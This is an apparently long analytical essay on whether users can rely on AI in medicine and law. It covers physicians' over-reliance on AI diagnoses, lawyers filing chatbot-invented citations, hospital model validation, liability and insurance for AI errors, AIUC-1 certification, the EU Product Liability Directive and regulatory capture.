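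A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may not have got it from the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

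The AI also raised the share of consultations in which at least one of the doctor's diagnoses was right, from 62.3% to 74.6%. Doctors could submit up to three. But the doctors working without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, which makes the AI look better than it would in a normal clinic. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give the most detailed account. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

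When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the model's answer had already persuaded them, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Still, physicians can become more confident in a mistake after reading a source.

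The model in the study was right on 171 of the 215 answers that physicians first got wrong, and on 473 of the 521 that they first got right. That makes 644 out of 736, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave.

In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone.

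These results don't mean that hospitals should remove the doctor, because software has an advantage on written cases, where someone has already picked out the relevant facts. But a doctor's signature under an AI's answer adds less protection than it seems to, and how much it adds depends partly on who signs. Junior doctors are more likely to accept wrong advice. They also gain the most from correct advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out, so a hospital that kept AI away from them would lose much of the benefit of using it.

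Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the comparison doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

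### Invented cases in court

Many lawyers have filed documents that cite cases an AI made up, even though lawyers ought to be good at checking AI. They know what a precedent looks like, can usually look one up in minutes, and can lose their licence for misleading a court.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. Not all of these involve lawyers, since people who represent themselves also use chatbots. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

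In one Arizona case, a judge sanctioned a lawyer after finding that 12 of the 19 cases the lawyer had cited were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). An Alabama lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

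Penalties like these make checking worth the time. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and she needs an hour to look up 19 cases, a $55,000 penalty justifies looking them up whenever the chance of incurring it is above about 1 in 180. Lawyers who don't check may not know how often the AI is wrong, especially if nobody complained about their earlier filings.

Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem persists despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The output of specialist products also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

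The database doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI and checked properly. The rise in cases may also partly reflect more use of AI and closer attention from judges. The cases show that expertise, a clear duty and a personal penalty are not always enough to make someone spend an hour checking. Courts at least have another safeguard, because the other side has every reason to look up the citations, whereas nobody has the same incentive to go through a doctor's notes looking for an AI's mistakes.

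### Choosing and monitoring the tool

A hospital can learn things about an AI that no doctor could learn from her own patients. In a local validation, the hospital runs the program on its patients' data and compares the predictions with the patients' outcomes. It counts the missed cases and false alarms, and checks whether they are more common among some groups of patients than others. It repeats the validation after launch because the patients and the software may change.

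Hospitals do this more often than they used to. In 2025, ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, published a survey of hospitals that use predictive AI, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The table shows the share that had tested all or most of their models on their own data in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
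| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 71% | 57% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |

A year earlier, the overall figures were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. An analysis led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota put the same 2023 survey's figures at 61% and 44%. Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, which is concerning because hospitals are supposed to vouch for the models they use.

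Belonging to a system makes much more difference to whether a hospital tests its AI models than size does. One likely reason is that a system can pay for one team of analysts and share the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that had built their own models tested more often. Most hospitals buy at least some of their models from the company that supplies their electronic records. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances.

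Money is only part of the difficulty, because a small hospital may not have enough patients. Suppose it wants to know what share of sepsis cases a program catches, to within five percentage points either way. If the true share is about 80%, it needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 250 patients with sepsis.

At 50 cases a year, a single hospital would need five years to do this, while a system of 20 such hospitals would need three months. The single hospital would need 50 years to get an equally precise figure for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

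A rougher test is still worth doing, because fifty cases would be more than enough to expose a program that misses two-thirds of patients with sepsis, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Pooled results also have a weakness, since good results at 19 hospitals can hide bad ones at the twentieth.

Hospitals also struggle to compare products before they buy. In comments on the White House's AI plan, UC San Diego said that dozens of sepsis models are on sale and that health systems can't compare even basic facts about them, such as which data they use. The data matter because a model that raises the alarm only after a doctor prescribes antibiotics isn't much help, since the doctor already suspects an infection by then.

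Shared testing would be the obvious solution. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, dropped its plan for a network of independent testing laboratories after objections about intellectual property and the influence of large companies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Some states are now setting up "sandboxes" in which companies can test health care AI. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, thinks the biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, as Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

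RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

The idea has some merit, because these centres have the patients, the statisticians and the follow-up data to find out whether a model works. But a centre that builds a model and then approves it for its own patients isn't independent, and its researchers may be reluctant to find fault with a colleague's work. An outside body would need to see the results. The proposal would also help small hospitals only if they could use the models too, and they would still need to test them locally.

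### Oversight on paper

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" that makes it easier to adopt bad algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

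Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that professionals can oversee algorithms well in the right conditions. Green himself discusses a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken scores. The staff had other information about each family and the authority to disagree, advantages that reviewers often lack. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green on overseers with many cases to review and little time. Reviewers also need feedback on their past decisions.

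This reply is right but limited, and accepting it means accepting much of Green's argument. Employers have to give reviewers a lighter caseload, follow-up data and permission to overrule the software, since reviewers can't arrange these themselves. Employers also have to find out whether these measures are enough. A hospital could do this by giving doctors stored cases with known AI errors during an ordinary shift and counting how many errors they catch. If the program is wrong for 5% of patients and the doctors catch 60% of its errors, 2% of patients are still exposed to a mistake. The hospital can then decide whether that is acceptable.

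## Liability and insurance

If the law makes a software company pay for AI mistakes that get past the doctor and the hospital, patients may have a reason to rely on its product without judging it themselves. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a motive to find them first, and it knows more about its product than any patient or regulator does.

Liability can also reduce users' losses from relying on a system by compensating them when it fails. This works only for harm that money can repair. A shopkeeper whose software miscalculates a tax bill may be no worse off after a payout, but a patient whose cancer a program missed will still be worse off after being compensated.

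### Three kinds of liability

Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a $50,000 test would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the test would be negligent under the formula. With a neural network, the injured person may struggle to show what the test would have found.

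Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does. If a medical chatbot harms ten people a year despite every reasonable precaution, its maker could double the number of users, and the number of victims, without owing damages under negligence, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm to all of them.

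Product liability covers harm from defective products and falls between negligence and strict liability. The victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which in practice is close to a negligence test.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) uses four factors to compare lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. Liability does better when companies know more about the risks than the authorities do, and it often costs less to run because courts act only after harm has happened. Regulation does better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims might never sue.

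Suppose a developer can fix a flaw for $2 million. Otherwise the flaw will harm 100 people, who will lose $50,000 each.

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay | Cheaper to fix the flaw? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every victim recovers the full loss | $5 million | Yes |
| One victim in five recovers it | $1 million | No |
| Every victim wins, but the developer has only $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
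| The same $5 million loss falls on a million people at $5 each | Almost nothing, unless they can sue as a group | No |

AI harms are often hard to address through liability. A patient may never learn that a program missed her tumour, and a job applicant may not know that software rejected her. A start-up may have too few assets to pay damages, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company. Still, developers' knowledge of their own systems is a strong argument for liability, because a regulator that knows less may set the wrong rule.

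Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. For example, a regulator could require a basic test of every medical chatbot, while the threat of lawsuits would push developers to fix dangers that only they knew about.

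### Who takes the blame

The maker of a faulty AI does not always pay for the harm it causes. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The rule makes sense for a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, because the doctor can check the patient's kidneys.

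Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The rule works less well for a program that misses 5% of tumours, because radiologists can be told the miss rate but can't tell which scans are affected. It doesn't stop a patient from suing over a defective design, and it offers little protection to a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised to patients.

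The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a broader version of the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over the failure. This protects the system's reputation and its makers.

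In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching a video and was partly to blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that usually needed no help, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

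Blaming the person who used an AI for its mistakes also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent them, and that incentive is what gives users warrant to rely on the AI. If doctors have to pay for these mistakes, they will be more careful, but they often fail to spot wrong advice even when they try. An injured patient may still get compensation, since doctors usually carry insurance, but later patients will be treated with the same software.

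### What an insurer's price can reveal

Most companies insure themselves against lawsuits, so the immediate pressure to be careful often comes from an insurer. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers can influence their customers' behaviour, including pricing, contract design and advice on preventing losses.

Suppose a company sells software that checks drug doses for pharmacies. An insurer would estimate how many claims to expect and set a premium to cover them. It might cover the company only if a pharmacist confirmed every unusually high dose. It could also inspect the product, by testing it or reading the company's records of errors, and charge more or refuse to renew if it found problems. It would exclude risks it couldn't price or didn't want.

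Now suppose two companies sell such software to the same number of pharmacies. The safer product causes one harmful error a year and the riskier one causes five, with an average claim of $40,000. If the insurer spends 65 cents of each dollar of premium on claims and the rest on costs and profit, then

premium = expected claims / 0.65

A buyer who knows these figures can calculate expected claims from the premium. A premium of $61,500 implies $40,000 of expected claims, or one claim a year. But the premium is informative only under certain conditions.

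| What the insurer knows and covers | Premium, safer product | Premium, riskier product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It knows both error rates and pays every claim in full | $61,500 | $307,700 |
| It can't tell the products apart | $184,600 | $184,600 |
| It pays at most $25,000 a year | $24,300 | $38,200 |
| Only one in ten victims of the riskier product claims | $61,500 | $30,800 |

With a low limit, and assuming that claims arrive independently, the riskier product costs only about 1.6 times as much to insure, although it causes five times as much harm. In the last row it costs less to insure than the safer product, because the premium depends on claims and the product's victims seldom make them. This could easily happen with medical software whose errors are hard to trace.

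Coverage limits for AI losses can be low. In Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a broker says that a general technology policy covering up to $5 million might pay only $25,000 for losses involving AI. Buyers also rarely see a vendor's premium. A hospital could ask for the premium, limits and exclusions, but a patient would be unlikely to learn any of this.

### Insurers as private regulators

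Omri Ben-Shahar, who with Schneider argued that mandatory disclosure fails consumers, is more optimistic about insurers. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), he and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often regulate behaviour better than governments can. Regulation requires expensive information, and insurers collect a lot of it through claims. According to a condensed version of the article from the Cato Institute, insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas government regulators are not paid for performance. One good precedent dates from the 1890s, when American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products.

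Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) doubt that insurers usually have the data or the incentive to reduce the risks they insure. They accept that insurers try to counteract moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, but think it is a mistake to expect insurance to replace much safety regulation.

The dose-checking software illustrates the incentive problem. If the insurer's profit is 5% of premiums, it earns about $15,400 a year from the riskier product and $3,100 from the safer one. It gains from any improvement made after it sets the price, but competition will eventually force the price down. It also has little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can copy. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further, arguing that insurers can profit from continuing danger, because ransom payments to hackers encourage more attacks and so increase demand for cyber insurance.

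Which side is right probably depends on the risk. Fires are common, visible and expensive, and their causes can often be established, so insurers could learn what prevents them. Insurers have little comparable experience with AI, and models change before insurers can gain much, so for now the sceptics seem closer to the truth.

### Exclusions for generative AI

For years, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". This began to change in July 2025, when the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that insurers could use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI.

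Three of them change commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses when other people claim against them for injury or damage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions from Verisk, the office's parent company:

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
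| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, is short and broad. It removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The definition plainly includes chatbots, but lawyers could argue over whether a patient's risk score is a "response".

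The words "arising out of" may matter even more. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the exclusion could apply to a builder who used a chatbot for only one cost estimate, if that estimate contributed to a later accident. Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. Berkley, for example, has an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

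The exclusions have spread quickly. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use the standard forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings across 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, and one filing can affect many policies or none, so this count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

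*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives two reasons why insurers exclude AI from coverage. Insurers have few past losses from which to set prices, and AI can turn one error into thousands of claims at once, as when a faulty inspection system passes an entire defective production run. An exclusion therefore does not necessarily reflect an expert judgment that AI is too unreliable to insure.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. It expects $1 million of claims a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so $2 million will nearly always cover a year's claims. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year. The AI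 is equally reliable for each business in both cases, but a small insurer could survive only the first.

A blanket exclusion also applies to good and bad products alike, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. A buyer would learn more if an insurer covered most dose-checking programs but refused one after testing it. A buyer can still infer from the exclusion that the vendor may have to pay claims from its own assets. If the vendor is small, its promise of compensation is worth less, and it has less incentive to be careful because it can't lose more than it has.

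### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

When insurers first excluded cyber risks, businesses could buy separate cyber policies. No insurer yet sells a comparable policy for AI risks under the normal state licensing system, according to Rosanes, but a specialist market is growing outside it.

Testudo, a start-up in the Lloyd's of London market, offers a policy that covers injury, property damage, defamation and financial loss caused by the outputs of generative AI. According to Independent Agent, Testudo planned to sell to businesses that use other companies' AI, but not yet to developers or to vendors that customise models. It also promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits". This is convenient for customers, but a policy sold without close inspection is weaker evidence that the insured system works.

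Armilla's policies depend more directly on performance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. To apply that test, somebody has to measure the chatbot's performance beforehand, and the results could also be useful to buyers.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to a certificate. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC wants insurance prices to reflect how safe each system is. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. According to Insurance Journal (2025), vendors go through audits and technical tests, and AIUC offers liability cover to them and their customers.

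Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a standard with more than 50 controls, annual audits and quarterly technical retests. The frequent retesting is a strength because AI products change often. But the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data, so buyers have to check that the certificate covers the product they are buying.

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, obtained insurance for its agents through AIUC-1 after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. By the rule of three, even a perfect result in a category of that size would show only that the failure rate on tests of that kind was below about 0.7%. That rate would be reassuring for a booking service, but less so for an agent that handles thousands of emergency calls.

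AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which raises the same concern as credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. Its founders reply that AIUC loses money if it certifies a bad agent, but the expected loss may be less than the revenue from certifying it. For example, if certifying a weak agent brings in $100,000 and adds a 2% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected loss is only $20,000. AIUC would lose even less if another insurer bore most of the loss. Buyers should therefore ask who pays the claims and up to what limit, as well as whether the agent passed.

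### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue over faulty software. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) settled a one-day discrepancy in the text, so the rules apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026.

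Several provisions of the EU Product Liability Directive address the reasons liability often fails for AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them, and the company then has to disprove them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make these presumptions easier to obtain. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that companies also can't use their terms of service to escape liability to injured people.

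Older products remain under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers change chatbots often, so the new rules could soon cover many older ones.

The directive still leaves gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not a job lost through a biased algorithm. Manufacturers in most countries can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers may try to use this defence for failures that no one predicted.

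Courts have yet to decide whether wrong advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a painful skin reaction, but the court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also says that information is not a product. But a chatbot is software, so a victim could argue that a defect in the software caused the bad advice.

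Implementation was behind schedule in the summer. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by about August and twelve with draft laws. A directive doesn't directly impose duties on private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its older law at first.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses aren't covered by the product rules, such as many rejected job applicants, therefore still depend mainly on national law and rules against discrimination.

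### American courts and bills in Congress

American courts have only begun to decide how product liability applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the case to continue, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

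In the same month as the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot could make mistakes, and the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it. The result was reasonable on those facts, but it shows how an on-screen warning can shift responsibility to users even if it barely helps them recognise errors.

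Members of Congress have proposed several ways to clarify or expand liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, a person suing over a dangerous design would normally have to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Proving that an alternative existed could be expensive, since the person suing would need experts who understood how the developer trained and tested its model.

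*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three recent bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could help people who never chose to use the AI. The other two bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations to test models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models. Its model bill would also void contracts that make customers cover the developer's legal costs, which would make it harder for developers to pass the cost of a failure on to a hospital or doctor.

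Other proposals offer companies legal protection in return for verification. As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their model. This could encourage companies to accept testing they would otherwise avoid. But users would lose much of the protection that liability gives them, so they would need to be confident in the tests. A fairer version might treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and withdraw that benefit if the developer had hidden a known danger from the certifier.

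### When approval blocks lawsuits

Federal regulation of medical devices in the United States already shows how one source of warrant can weaken another. Under a 1976 law, states can't impose safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court has treated many injury lawsuits as state requirements, because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect demanding a different design.

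In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed. The device had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which tests whether a product is equivalent to an earlier one. The Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had not imposed a specific design that they could conflict with.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews a device's safety and effectiveness. The Supreme Court barred the patient's main claims because the manufacturer could not change the approved design without the FDA's permission. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's requirements, for example by building a device differently from the approved design.

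Patients therefore tend to get either a more strictly reviewed device or a stronger right to sue. The *Riegel* rule affects very few AI devices today because hardly any have gone through premarket approval. If the FDA required premarket approval for more of them, patients would get better evidence before a device went on sale but could lose most of their legal claims afterwards.

This may be a good trade if the FDA's review is thorough. But a company may discover a danger after approval, when it knows more than the regulator and the threat of lawsuits would be most useful. It must report serious problems to the FDA, but a patient who is hurt before the agency acts may have no claim. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing lawsuits over dangers that a company knew about and failed to report. A similar question now arises for AI more generally. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block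 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws. Whether users benefited would depend on who could enforce the federal duty and which state claims survived.

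## Capture: when the certifier serves the certified

Capture means that a regulator or certifier has come to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. This matters to a patient who loses her right to sue because a device has federal approval, since she then depends on the agency that approved it.

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can keep out competitors. Capture can also weaken rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this corrosive capture. A captured AI regulator might demand tests that only the largest companies can afford, or it might demand almost none.

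Some influence is material. Companies can donate to politicians, threaten lawsuits or offer officials jobs. Boeing had power over the careers of the employees who certified its aircraft for the FAA. Other influence is informational, because a regulator that needs a company's data and engineers to understand a product sees mostly what the company shows it. Influence can also be cultural. Officials who spend years with an industry can come to share its outlook, perhaps without noticing.

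Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, predicted cultural capture in 1892. He advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older.

### Why a lenient decision doesn't prove capture

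Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
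- show that the industry intended this and did enough to cause a good part of the change.

Showing that an industry benefited or had a motive isn't enough to prove capture, since nearly every regulation helps somebody. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline market, probably comes closest to passing the test for capture, but even there they find proof of the airlines' role elusive.

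It is hard to tell whether the FDA's decision in January 2026 not to regulate some software that scores patients' health risks was a case of capture. The decision clearly benefited companies that sell risk scores. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using laws that Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest. Congress exempted only software that clinicians can check for themselves, which they can hardly do with risk scores. One can therefore reasonably argue that policy moved away from the law's purpose, although the FDA reads the law differently.

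The test also requires evidence that those companies brought the change about, such as a draft that copied a company's proposal. The FDA's leaders had their own reasons for the change. Three months earlier, its commissioner, Marty Makary, had promised a "pro-innovation" approach in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. Suppose that a captured agency would have made this change 90% of the time, and an independent agency with Makary's views 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that companies had captured the FDA should then raise that estimate to only 27%.

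A patient has no institutional warrant for relying on a risk score that no outsider has checked, whether the check is missing because of lobbying or sincere optimism. Proof of capture therefore matters less to her than to people deciding how to reform the agency.

### The objection

Capture threatens the case for institutional warrant as follows:

1. A certificate gives users warrant only if the certifier is independent of the developer.
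2. Most people with the expertise to test advanced AI work for developers or take their money.
3. So a certifier has to give up either some expertise or some independence.
4. This choice is hardest for the newest and most complex systems, which users are also least able to judge.

Institutional warrant is therefore weakest where users need it most.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people have the mix of technical and governance skills that AI auditing needs, and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the most advanced systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

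The third premise is weaker, because "taking a developer's money" covers very different arrangements. An auditor whom the developer can replace next year is in a different position from one paid a fixed fee from a fund that all developers contribute to.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this difference matters. In Gujarat, India, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

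The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% were.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came closer to the repeat measurements.

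Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows how reliable a passing report was, assuming the repeat measurements were correct.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
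| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
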